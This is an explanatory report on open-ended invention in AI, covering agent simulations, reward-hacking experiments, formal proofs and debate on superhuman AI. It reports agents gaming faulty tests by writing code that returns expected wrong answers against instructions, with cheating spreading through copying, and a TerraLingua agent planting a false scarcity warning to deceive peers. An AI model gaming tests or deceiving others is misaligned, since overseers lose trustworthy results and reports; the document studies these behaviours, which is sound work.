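In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and their colleagues proposed giving artificial agents a similar advantage. They used a language model to vary programs that built simulated walking machines. Their larger proposal was for agents to place their inventions in a shared environment, where the inventions would create new opportunities for other agents. This is the same argument as the one about trees and giraffes, with inventions in place of species. An agent that finds a ramp might invent a bridge, and the bridge might lead others to places where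 they need something else. This could continue without any change to the language model, because the inventions would accumulate in the environment.

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this proposal. The experiment begins with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, all running the same language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each agent loses a unit of energy per step and can regain energy by eating. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. Agents can also reproduce, send messages, and give energy to their neighbours or steal it.

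The inventions are notes that an agent can write and leave on the grid, where any agent that reaches them can read, edit, take or destroy them. The language model never changes, and each agent keeps only a short private memory from one step to the next, so notes are the main way knowledge can outlast the agents that acquired it.

In one run, early notes about first encounters led to proposals for collaboration. Later agents developed these into a protocol for sharing energy, and then into a master plan that also drew on other agents' maps of food. But one agent wrote a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and recorded in its reasoning that it wanted to keep the others away.

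The researchers compared eight versions of the world, with five random seeds each. A run ended after 3,000 steps or when the population died out. The table covers three of the versions. A note counts as highly novel if it scored above 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 5. A lineage is a chain of notes in which each builds on an earlier one.

| Version of the world | Average length of run | Notes per agent | Highly novel notes | Average longest lineage |
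|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, short memory | 1,671 steps | 5.31 | 0.21% | 175 |
| Same, but agents cannot see existing notes | 2,251 steps | 3.29 | 0.12% | shallow |
| Abundant food, longer memory | 419 steps | 3.70 | 1.06% | 102 |

Agents that could not see existing notes each wrote 38% fewer notes, and their populations split into more numerous, looser groups. When agents had abundant food and a longer memory, a larger share of their notes was highly novel, but lineages were shorter. *TerraLingua* interprets this as more novelty with less building on earlier work.

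### How far to trust these numbers

The most convincing finding is that shared notes lead agents to write more. The shallow lineages add little support, since agents can hardly build on notes they can't see. But five runs per version is a small sample when some populations last many times longer than others. All the agents also used the same fairly small language model, and a stronger one might write or reuse notes quite differently.

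The novelty scores are harder to interpret. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each note five times by comparing it with all the earlier notes in the same run. A note from the first step, "Hello, I'm alive!", scored 5 out of 5. An offer to trade or cooperate, written one step later, scored 1. Scoring well becomes harder as a run continues because each note is compared with more earlier notes.

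This could make the versions appear to differ in novelty when they don't. Suppose every run yields ten highly novel notes early on and only variations afterwards. Highly novel notes would then make up 1% of a short run with 1,000 notes, but 0.2% of a long run with 5,000. The three versions in the table follow this pattern, with the largest share in the shortest runs and the smallest in the longest. Multiplying each share by the length of the run, as a crude correction, reduces the ratio of the highest to the lowest from nearly 9 to about 1.6.

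The version in which agents were instructed to be creative is weak counterevidence. Its populations died out after 108 steps on average, yet only 0.19% of their notes were highly novel. But these agents hardly ever reproduced, so the five runs probably had only about 100 agents and fewer than 1,000 notes in total, of which 0.19% would be about two notes.

The length of the runs also affects how deep the lineages get. The populations with abundant food reached a depth of 102 in an average of 419 steps, or about 24 links per 100 steps, compared with about 10 for the standard populations. The well-fed agents may have built on each other's work faster but died out sooner. However, their notes scored slightly lower for complexity (0.63 against 0.68), which gives some support to the paper's interpretation.

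The comparison also changes food supply and memory length at the same time. Another version kept food scarce and lengthened only the memory, from one step to 20. Its populations lasted 755 steps, and its agents wrote 2.84 notes each, down from 5.31 with the shorter memory. Longer memory therefore seems to have reduced output, perhaps because the agents had more to process. Adding abundant food shortened the runs further but raised output to 3.70 notes, so the low output in the abundant world is probably due to the longer memory rather than the food.

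Even the standard version provides little evidence about whether novelty could continue forever. The notes can't change the physical world, so an agent can write a plan for a wall but can't build one. Agents have the same ten actions however sophisticated the notes become. Late in one run, the agents kept returning to the same dispute despite their shared memory. Some ordered everyone to report to a command hub, others replied with manifestos for freedom, and then new orders appeared with threats attached.

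### Copying a strategy that works

Inventions accumulate only if agents adopt what others have found. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. Most of the agents used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code to suit particular test inputs, and to report any problem they could not solve. An agent could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It cheated if it made the test pass, for instance by writing code to return the wrong answer the test expected.

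In some experiments, agents could open a file showing their teammates' submissions and whether each one had passed an automatic check.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had almost always rejected it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbours | 2% |
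| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

In the networks, each agent saw the unlabelled previous work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

The agents picked up an idea and not just a piece of text, since every cheat in the first experiment was original code. Vaid considers two explanations, that agents treat the label as permission or that they learn a method from the cheat. The evidence supports both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters. But most agents still copied, and even an anonymous piece of cheating code raised the rate of cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

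The effect was far from universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how a strategy spreads than of how it arises.

Habits passed less easily through written notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. Earlier agents had left behind both the notes and the file of teammates' code, but only the file contained a working cheat for the problem at hand. What agents leave behind may not help later agents much unless it fits the problem they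 face.

Copying can turn a rare discovery into common behaviour without any change to the model. A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time, and would have had little reason to expect 94% in a team. But copying doesn't create new strategies, and in these teams it made the agents more alike.

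## Which environments have been proved open-ended, and which proved not to be?

No experiment can run forever, but researchers can sometimes prove what would happen if one did. So far they have done this only for environments much simpler than a game of hide-and-seek.

### Why a closed system must repeat itself

A closed deterministic system is one that receives nothing from outside and involves no chance. If its state consists of n bits, it must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps. For example, a machine with three switches and a fixed rule that works out their next setting from the present one has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible settings, so it must repeat one within eight steps. It then goes round the same cycle forever, because the same setting always leads to the same next setting.

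The limit rarely matters in practice. A system with only 89 bits could have run at a billion steps per second since the Big Bang without having to repeat a state. The simulated worlds in the earlier experiments had far more bits than that, so repetition can't explain their plateaus.

### Letting an outside system change the rules

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017) tried to get around the limit by splitting a system into an organism and an environment. The organism is a ring of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A rule sets each cell's next value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A ring of seven cells with a fixed rule must repeat a state within 2⁷ = 128 steps.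 The environment is a second ring that can change the organism's rule while it runs.

In the version that interested Adams and colleagues most, the change also depends on the organism's own state. At each step, the program counts how often each three-cell pattern occurs in the two rings. If a pattern in the organism is at least as common there as in the environment, the program flips the rule's output for that pattern. Suppose 101 is the only such pattern and the organism is using Rule 30, whose outputs are 00011110. The third digit, which is the output for 101, flips to give 00111110, or Rule 62. The same row of cells can now have different successors at different times, so an organism that returns to an old state need not repeat its old path.

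Adams and colleagues call an organism open-ended if its sequence of states or of rules runs for more than 2ʷ steps without repeating, where w is the number of cells, and if no single fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states. The table shows the share of sampled runs that met both conditions.

| How the organism's rule changes | 3 cells | 5 cells | 7 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |
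| Depends on both rings, which are the same size | 0.02% | 3.41% | 1.06% |
| Depends on both rings, environment 2.5 times as large | 28.14% | 8.64% | 5.34% |
| Copied from an eight-cell environment | 42.47% | 10.43% | 0.7% |
| Flips at random | 7.42% | 2.76% | 0.00047% |

Random changes did badly in the larger rings, partly because once all the cells are equal, they have identical neighborhoods and stay equal under any rule. Adams and colleagues conclude that only the state-dependent version keeps working as systems grow. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the copying version could use only eight environment cells, one for each output of the rule. Its decline may be due more to the size of its environment than to its independence from the organism's state.

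Adams and colleagues accept that only part of a system can be open-ended in their sense. With seven cells in each ring, the organism's cells, its rule and the environment's cells make up 7 + 8 + 7 = 22 bits. Together they form a closed deterministic system, which must repeat within 2²², or about 4.2 million, steps. An outside influence can therefore keep the organism from repeating for far more than 128 steps, but not for more than 4.2 million. Adams and colleagues expected richer behaviour from organisms that change their environment in return, as the hosts and parasites in Avida did, but they did not test any.

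### Unlimited memory and undecidable questions

With unlimited memory, even a program that only counts upwards never repeats a state, so inventiveness needs a stricter test than not repeating. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) set one in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*. They consider systems that repeatedly adapt to their environment, and require the complexity of the adapted states to keep growing without large setbacks. Their measures of complexity treat random strings as simple, so a system can't pass the test by producing noise.

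They prove that if a deterministic system passes this test, no program can list infinitely many of the times at which it is adapted. Finding those times is an undecidable problem, like telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Suppose a short program could find them. Anyone could then compute the i-th adapted state from that program, the system's rule, its starting state and the number i. Only i changes from one adapted state to the next, and most large numbers are patternless strings of digits, which make the description longer without adding structure. Infinitely many adapted states would therefore have hardly more structure than the first, so the system would fail the test.

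This shows that undecidability is necessary for one demanding kind of open-endedness, but not that it is sufficient. The example that passes the test, which comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is a system that searches for the longest-running programs that eventually stop. No computer can run it, because it has to determine which programs stop. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026), a largely philosophical paper, extends this kind of reasoning to AI. It argues that a system with a fixed architecture and starting point cannot generate irreducibly new information, and that connecting finitely many such systems does not remove the limit.

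*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* describes experiments inspired by the undecidability theorem. Each network had 100 switches, and each switch's next setting depended on the settings of a few others. The researchers compared fixed rules with several kinds of uncertain ones, simulating 1,000 networks for a million steps at each level of connectivity. They scored a run of T steps as follows:

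Ω(T) = (1/T²) × Σ dₖ × cₖ

Episode k is a stretch of duration dₖ in which the network keeps returning to settings it has already visited, and cₖ is the length of the cycle that began the episode. To score high, a network must enter long cycles and stay in them for a long time. A network that spends the whole run in one cycle of length 10 scores 10 × 10⁶/10¹² = 0.00001, and one that never revisits a setting scores 0.

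Networks with fixed rules scored almost nothing. When all switches updated together, the best mechanism in sparsely connected networks was occasionally swapping one complete set of rules for another. In densely connected networks, the best mechanism was making some outputs depend on whether any, or all, of a chosen group of switches were on. Flipping individual outputs at random consistently did badly. Swapping rule sets stopped helping when the wiring was uneven and the switches updated at random times.

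The experiments tell us less about undecidability itself. The mechanisms introduce chance, and the study calls them only "undecidability-adjacent". A network of 100 switches also has a finite number of settings, and the study shows that its score can never exceed 2¹⁰⁰/T. In a long enough run, the score falls towards zero under every mechanism. The results show which networks stay active for a million steps, but not whether any could do so forever.

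### Information that earns a reward

Instead of repetition or complexity, Zhu and Van Roy look at whether an agent can keep finding information that helps it earn more.

They study *bandits*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In each round, the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, usually with some random noise. The agent has to learn which actions are good by trying them, and its actions never change the environment. A commuter choosing a route each morning faces a bandit if traffic conditions never change and other drivers don't react to her choices.

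The *mutual information* between two things is the average reduction in uncertainty about one that comes from learning the other. Zhu and Van Roy measure it in *nats*, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. They define the *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ as the least information an agent's choice must contain about the environment to earn ρ on average:

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the average reward is at least ρ

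Here θ stands for the hidden facts about the environment, A for the chosen action and I for mutual information.

Suppose the commuter has ten routes. One saves ten minutes, the others save nothing, and she doesn't know at first which one it is. If she chooses blindly, she saves one minute on average, so the bit-equivalent of one minute is 0. To save ten minutes every time, she has to know the right route, which takes log 10, or about 2.3 nats, of information. Saving five minutes on average takes about 0.51 nats, because she needs to choose correctly only half the time.

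Zhu and Van Roy calculate the bit-equivalent of the agent's expected reward for each round and average the results over T rounds. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. For example, if the bit-equivalent rises by 2 nats each round, the average is about 1,000 nats after 1,000 rounds and 2,000 nats after 2,000. This test replaces Hughes and colleagues' definition for the rest of the section.

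### Environments that fail

An agent can't use information it doesn't have, so the average bit-equivalent can't exceed the total information the agent has gathered. If that total grows more slowly than T for every agent, the environment is not open-ended.

Gathering plenty of information is not enough, however. If the commuter could measure a route's travel time without error, the endless decimal places would contain infinite information. But she uses what she learns only to choose one of ten routes, and identifying one of ten routes takes at most log 10 nats, or about 2.3. Her average bit-equivalent therefore can't exceed that limit, however long she commutes and however large the rewards are. A million routes would raise the limit to 13.8 nats.

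Having infinitely many routes does little to make the commuter's environment open-ended if she has to judge each route separately. Zhu and Van Roy assume that the routes' average rewards are independent draws from one distribution, so trying one route reveals nothing about the others. Suppose the routes are numbered in the order in which she first tries them. After T rounds she has tried at most T, and the best of those is on average at least as good as whatever she chose. Naming the best of T routes takes at most log T nats, or about 6.9 after 1,000 rounds and 13.8 after a million. This limit keeps rising, but far too slowly for the environment to be open-ended.

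Zhu and Van Roy also prove that environments are not open-ended when actions combine a fixed number of ingredients. Suppose a drink mixes ten ingredients in any proportions, and its score is the weighted sum of their unknown values. Infinitely many drinks are possible, but the agent has only ten numbers to learn. If those values and the noise each have a variance of 1, the total information after T rounds is at most 5 log(1 + T) + 0.5 nats. That is about 35 nats after 1,000 rounds and 70 after a million, since each further round mostly refines numbers the agent already knows fairly well. The same conclusion holds for Gaussian process bandits, a standard family of problems with infinitely many ingredients, because later ingredients matter less and less.

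These results show that unlimited rewards alone do not keep learning worthwhile. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes an environment with unlimited rewards in which an agent can always earn faster by learning more, so the best agent never stops exploring. The commuter with endless unrelated routes can also have unlimited rewards, if the distribution has no upper end, but her environment still fails the test.

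### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment is the *insatiable linear bandit*. The agent is like a shopkeeper with an endless catalogue of products. Each product makes or loses a fixed amount per day, and these amounts follow a bell curve with an average of −£1 and a variance of 1, so about 16% of products are profitable. Each day she can stock any finite selection, and she sees only the total profit, with random noise added.

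If she knew the value of M products, she would stock the profitable ones and leave out the rest. Her expected profit would be

M × [φ(1) − Φ(−1)] ≈ M × (0.242 − 0.159) ≈ 0.083M

where φ(1) is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation from its centre and Φ(−1) is the share of the curve that lies beyond that point. With 100 known products, she would stock about 16 and make about £8.33 a day. With 200, she would make twice as much.

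Every pound of expected profit takes at least 2 nats of information. If she stocks x products on average without knowing anything about them, her expected loss is £x. Zhu and Van Roy prove that I nats of information can improve this by at most £√(2Ix), so her expected profit is at most £(√(2Ix) − x), which reaches its maximum of £I/2 when x = I/2. An expected profit of £5 therefore has a bit-equivalent of at least 10 nats. The bit-equivalent is at most about 27 nats, because learning which of the first 61 products are profitable takes about 0.44 nats per product and would be enough to earn £5.

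The remaining problem is to find an agent that learns fast enough. *Thompson sampling*, a standard bandit algorithm, fails. In each round it makes a random guess at the hidden facts, based on what it has learned, and acts as if the guess were true. For a product the shopkeeper has never stocked, the guess is positive 16% of the time. There are infinitely many such products, so she would have to stock infinitely many of them, which the rules don't allow. If she were restricted to the first 10,000 products, she could follow the algorithm, but at the start she would stock about 1,587 of them by guesswork and lose about £1,587 a day. A larger catalogue would increase this initial loss.

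Fixing a cap on the number of products she considers keeps her losses manageable but limits what she can achieve. If she only ever considers the first M products, she has 2ᴹ possible selections, and naming one takes at most M log 2 nats. For 100 products that is about 69 nats, whichever learning algorithm she uses and however long she runs the shop. Those 100 products still allow about 10³⁰ selections, so capping the useful information can still leave far more strategies than anyone could list.

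Zhu and Van Roy solve this with a cap that grows. They divide time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on, and use Thompson sampling with a cap equal to a small fixed fraction, α, of each period's length. In a long period of n days, the cap is αn products, so the best selection would earn about 0.083αn² in total. The losses from learning are roughly proportional to α²n². Halving α halves the potential earnings but cuts the losses to about a quarter, so the earnings exceed the losses if α is small enough. Total profit then grows with the square of time, and daily profit and the average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time.

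The proof applies only to a very cautious shopkeeper, because its constants require α to be below about 0.000055, or one new product for every 18,000 days. A less cautious one might well succeed, since the proof's bounds are loose. But no agent can exceed linear growth in this environment, because each day supplies only one noisy number.

### Why combining matters

The insatiable bandit and the endless list of unrelated routes both offer an infinite supply of options, some of them good, and both let the agent test new ones at a steady rate. They differ in whether the agent can use many good options at once. The commuter can take only one route each morning, so a new route helps only if it beats her previous best. The shopkeeper can add a good new product to all the others.

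The table compares two shopkeepers who each know the exact value of the same number of products. One must stock exactly one product, and the other may stock any selection.

| Products known | One product: expected profit | One product: information needed | Any selection: expected profit | Any selection: information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £0.54 | at most 2.3 nats | £0.83 | at least 1.7 nats |
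| 1,000 | £2.24 | at most 6.9 nats | £83 | at least 167 nats |
| 1,000,000 | £3.86 | at most 13.8 nats | £83,315 | at least 166,631 nats |

Combining components produces unbounded novelty only if the supply of components is endless and later components are worth about as much as earlier ones. The drink with ten ingredients shows that combining alone is not enough. This fits the experiments with Enhanced POET and Avida, where innovation depended on a supply of new challenges or rewards, but those systems are too complicated for the theorems to cover.

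An environment can be open-ended even if its reward is bounded. In a variant of the insatiable bandit, the reward can never exceed 1 because the total value of the selected components passes through an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 but never reaches it. Zhu and Van Roy prove that the noiseless case of this variant is also open-ended, because each step closer to 1 takes more information. A reward of 0.99 has a bit-equivalent of at least 7.8 nats, 0.999 at least 12.4 and 0.9999 at least 17.0. These rewards differ so little that an observer who watched only the reward would think the agent had plateaued long ago.

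### How far the proofs reach

The insatiable bandit is open-ended only for an agent with unlimited memory. An agent that stores what it has learned in n bits of memory can base its choices on at most n log 2 nats of information, by the same argument as for the fixed cap. For one gigabyte, the limit is about 5.5 billion nats. Like the repetition bound, that limit is distant, but it means no physical computer can meet the definition if the run never ends. A human designer also has to supply the growing cap, choosing in advance what the agent should learn about next. Zhu and Van Roy hope that future agents won't need such a schedule.

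A more serious restriction is that bandits have no changing state. The shopkeeper can't go bankrupt, build a second shop or attract customers who return the next day. In most real environments, an action changes which actions are possible or worthwhile later, as when a hider in Baker and colleagues' game locks a ramp. Bandits also contain no other agents. A rival that learned to copy the shopkeeper's best products would change their value, so she would face a new problem with the same catalogue. Zhu and Van Roy name changing states and changing environments as the next step for their theory. No one has yet proved whether hide-and-seek, XLand or a computer's command line used by a language model is open-ended. The log 10 limit doesn't carry over to an agent that can perform its ten actions in sequence, because there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 actions.

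The measure also captures little about variety. The shopkeeper does the same thing forever, testing products and keeping the profitable ones. This is exploratory novelty in Taylor's terms, because anyone could describe every possible selection before she opened the shop. An agent that kept inventing new kinds of behaviour without earning more would score nothing for it.

An environment with a low bit-equivalent can still be dangerous. The bit-equivalent measures the information needed to earn a reward, and an action can do great harm whether or not it earns one. An agent that can press one of ten buttons cannot have a bit-equivalent above 2.3 nats, even if one of the buttons opens a dam.

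## Does superhuman AI require open-endedness?

These theorems don't settle whether a very capable AI has to be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that it does. If they are right, developers who keep an AI from inventing indefinitely also prevent it from becoming superhuman.

### The argument and its missing premise

The argument has three steps:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
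2. People and societies build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. A superhuman AI must therefore be open-ended, which means that it keeps producing things that are novel and learnable to an observer.

The conclusion that superhuman AI requires open-endedness also needs the premise that invention is one of the tasks a superhuman AI must do. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division, and a machine with ten thousand skills of that kind would be superhuman at a wide range of tasks without inventing anything. The premise is reasonable, since few people would call an AI superhuman if it couldn't do research, but the requirement for open-endedness then comes from how we define "superhuman".

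Even then, the argument wrongly assumes that an AI able to discover things will never stop discovering them. Suppose the best mathematician alive proves 200 important theorems in her career. An AI that proved 2,000 better ones and then stopped would still have outdone her. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to regularly achieve what only large organisations of experts can do over an extended period, but a finite record of achievements would meet that bar too.

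Hughes and colleagues have a partial answer, because their definition allows a system to be open-ended up to some horizon. The claim is then that a superhuman AI must keep inventing for a long time, which is easier to believe but much weaker, since AdA counts as open-ended in the same sense even though it levelled off after about a month.

Narrow superhuman systems don't settle whether superhuman AI requires open-endedness. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases such as AlphaGo and concludes that optimising a reward alone can produce some forms of creativity on constrained problems. Hughes and colleagues can accept this, because they count AlphaGo as open-ended within Go. They doubt that self-play like AlphaGo's could by itself lead to new science, which often combines ideas from distant fields.

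### Why fixed data might not be enough

They give a foundation model trained on a fixed dataset as an example of a system that is not open-ended, and compare it to the television showing static. Since the model learned its data, the data must be learnable, and an observer who learned it too would eventually find nothing new in the model's output. Each text might be one nobody had read before, but it would be another draw from a distribution the observer already knew.

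This applies only to an observer who can model the whole dataset, and no person can. Hughes and colleagues also concede that the data isn't really fixed. Developers retrain their models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions. A model's output also depends on its *context*, the text it receives as input, so it could keep combining ideas in new ways if something outside it checked the results.

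The point about context is serious. Suppose a model that has finished training proves a small theorem, saves it to a file, and reads the file before attempting the next proof. Its proofs are no longer independent draws from one distribution, because each can build on all the earlier ones. The comparison with static then fails, even though the model itself has not changed.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that the necessary data would be hard to collect. A model could learn to invent from a fixed dataset only if the dataset showed people inventing, and people seldom keep a full record of how their ideas develop. Cao and Yang (2026) similarly complain in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that existing texts mostly show concepts such as entropy already in use. Hughes and colleagues claim only that nobody is likely to collect a suitable dataset efficiently in advance, which is a weaker claim than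 the word "essential" in their title implies. They don't rule out such a dataset, since any superhuman AI will have consumed some total amount of data by the time it exists.

### Four routes and a forecast

They propose four overlapping ways to make foundation models open-ended:

1. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions shape the experience it learns from. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, does something similar without retraining its language model. It sets itself goals, writes code to achieve them, and keeps the code that works in a library.
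2. Self-improvement, in which a model evaluates and revises its own work, or uses tools to learn things that its training data left out.
3. Task generation, in which a program keeps supplying tasks that are difficult but learnable. The tasks could come from the internet or from a learned simulator of the world.
4. Evolutionary search, in which a language model makes sensible changes to texts or programs and a selection rule decides which to keep.

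They also forecast that improvement in foundation models from scaling alone, on passively collected data, would "soon plateau". AI progress as a whole has not plateaued. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year, from better chips (1.5 times), more investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). They also cite evidence that progress on many benchmarks has sped up in recent years.

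This doesn't refute the forecast, because leading developers no longer rely on passive data alone. They also use reinforcement learning, and their models reason at length before answering. Genewein and colleagues think that data from models' own actions may make up for a shortage of good human data, though they still list the shortage as an open problem. It is hard to say what passive data alone would have achieved by now. The change of method is close to what Hughes and colleagues recommended, which supports their view, but developers would also have made it if the new methods were merely cheaper.

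### Searching a space or changing it

Genewein and colleagues describe intelligence as search, with prediction as a search through possible explanations and planning as a search through possible strategies. On this view, a suitable open-ended search would get better at almost everything with enough computing power. That would make open-endedness sufficient for superhuman AI, but Hughes and colleagues need to show that it is necessary.

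Blind search is too slow in practice, so designers build in assumptions that narrow it. These assumptions can also limit how much a system gains from more computing power, much as POET's encoding limited its obstacle courses. Genewein and colleagues also describe a route to superhuman AI that doesn't require brilliant individual systems. If AI levelled off near human ability while computing kept getting cheaper, a developer could run millions of copies, and the group might outperform any human organisation. The group might still be open-ended, as human society seems to be.

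They then ask whether a superintelligence would have to be unusually creative. They borrow the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing framework and creating a new one, and suggest that creating frameworks may be the hallmark of superintelligence. AI's achievements arguably belong mostly to the first two kinds. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. The test would be very hard, but an AI could pass it once and never invent anything again.

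Cao and Yang make a stronger demand, and they think today's systems fall short of open-ended intelligence in two ways. The *vocabulary gap* is the difficulty of inventing new concepts and keeping them for reuse. The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of judging a concept whose value will appear only later. We can check immediately whether a program passes its tests, but when the concept of entropy was introduced, nobody could check how useful it would be to theories that did not yet exist.

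They propose that a new concept should pay for itself by shortening the solutions to many problems. Suppose defining it takes 50 symbols, and it shortens each of 20 solutions from 30 symbols to 20. The total falls from 600 to 50 + 400 = 450. The concept should also bring some problem within reach that was too hard before. (These two conditions clash as written. Cao and Yang give an unsolved problem an infinite length, so a single newly solved problem makes the old total infinite, and any finite new total is shorter. Comparing only the problems that were already solvable would fix this.)

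Cao and Yang rank AI systems on four levels. Chatbots that only answer are at the bottom. Systems on the second level improve their answers in a loop, using a fixed vocabulary and a fixed test. The third level includes systems such as DreamCoder, which saves useful pieces of program as new building blocks. The top level is for systems that invent both concepts and the standards for judging them, and Cao and Yang find no clear example. The ranking helps describe kinds of novelty, but it doesn't show that a superhuman AI would have to reach the top level.

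### What retraining can and cannot reach

In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse a loop in which a model generates candidates, a checker accepts some of them, and the model trains on everything accepted so far. They find that the loop can get stuck on its early successes. Suppose two ideas start equally likely, and each round of training doubles the odds in favour of the one the checker has already accepted. After 20 rounds the odds are about a million to one, and the model may never try the other idea.

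The remedy is to pull the model back towards a fixed starting distribution in every round. If each round first replaces the odds with their square root and then doubles them, they rise from 1 to 2, then to 2.8 and 3.4, but never pass 4. The model still learns from its successes but keeps trying other things.

Retraining of this kind can't make a model produce an output it gives a probability of exactly zero. That takes another source of novelty, such as mutation, combination or a hint from a person. Language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the main obstacle for them is the number of attempts needed. Avestimehr and colleagues show that if a few discoveries are easy to make and the rest are increasingly rare, making D discoveries can take a number of attempts proportional to D^α, where α is greater than 1. With α = 2, ten times as many discoveries take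 a hundred times as many attempts. The loop could keep making discoveries forever, but an observer limited to a fixed number of attempts would see them become less frequent.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses the evolutionary approach. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and good programs become starting points for later changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 (7 × 7) required by applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

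The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine was a theoretical design that would change itself only after proving that the change would help. The newer system tests its changes instead. It keeps an archive of working versions, and new versions can descend from any of them, including mediocre ones. The language model inside the agent stays the same.

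Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages. It improved much less when it could build only on its latest version. This agrees with the evidence from POET that discarded branches can contain stepping stones.

People chose the tests for both systems, and a benchmark score can't rise above 100%. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. Cao and Yang count this system as a partial exception to the rule that AI systems don't revise their own standards.

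### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about which polynomial formulas can be reversed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the result.

Claude's first attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis failed. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that it places all the non-trivial zeros on one line, which would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on this line. In August, Anthropic reported that a research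 version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2% but had not proved the full hypothesis.

Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm whose core an internal Claude model found on October 16 with no human input. 3-SAT is the famous problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of the choices. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis said that the exponent could never fall below some fixed fraction of n. In the new algorithm, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. The model found the core in 14 million tokens of output, or very roughly ten million words. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

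On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Lean's community certified it the next day. The discovery took months of expert guidance. Citing Quanta Magazine, Torres contrasts it with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

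These results are strong evidence that an AI can make discoveries that had eluded experts for decades. They also show that a failure is weak evidence of a plateau, since the proof came only about three months after the failed attempt. But each result is a single, finite discovery, and the 3-SAT model did not have to keep inventing forever to find its algorithm.

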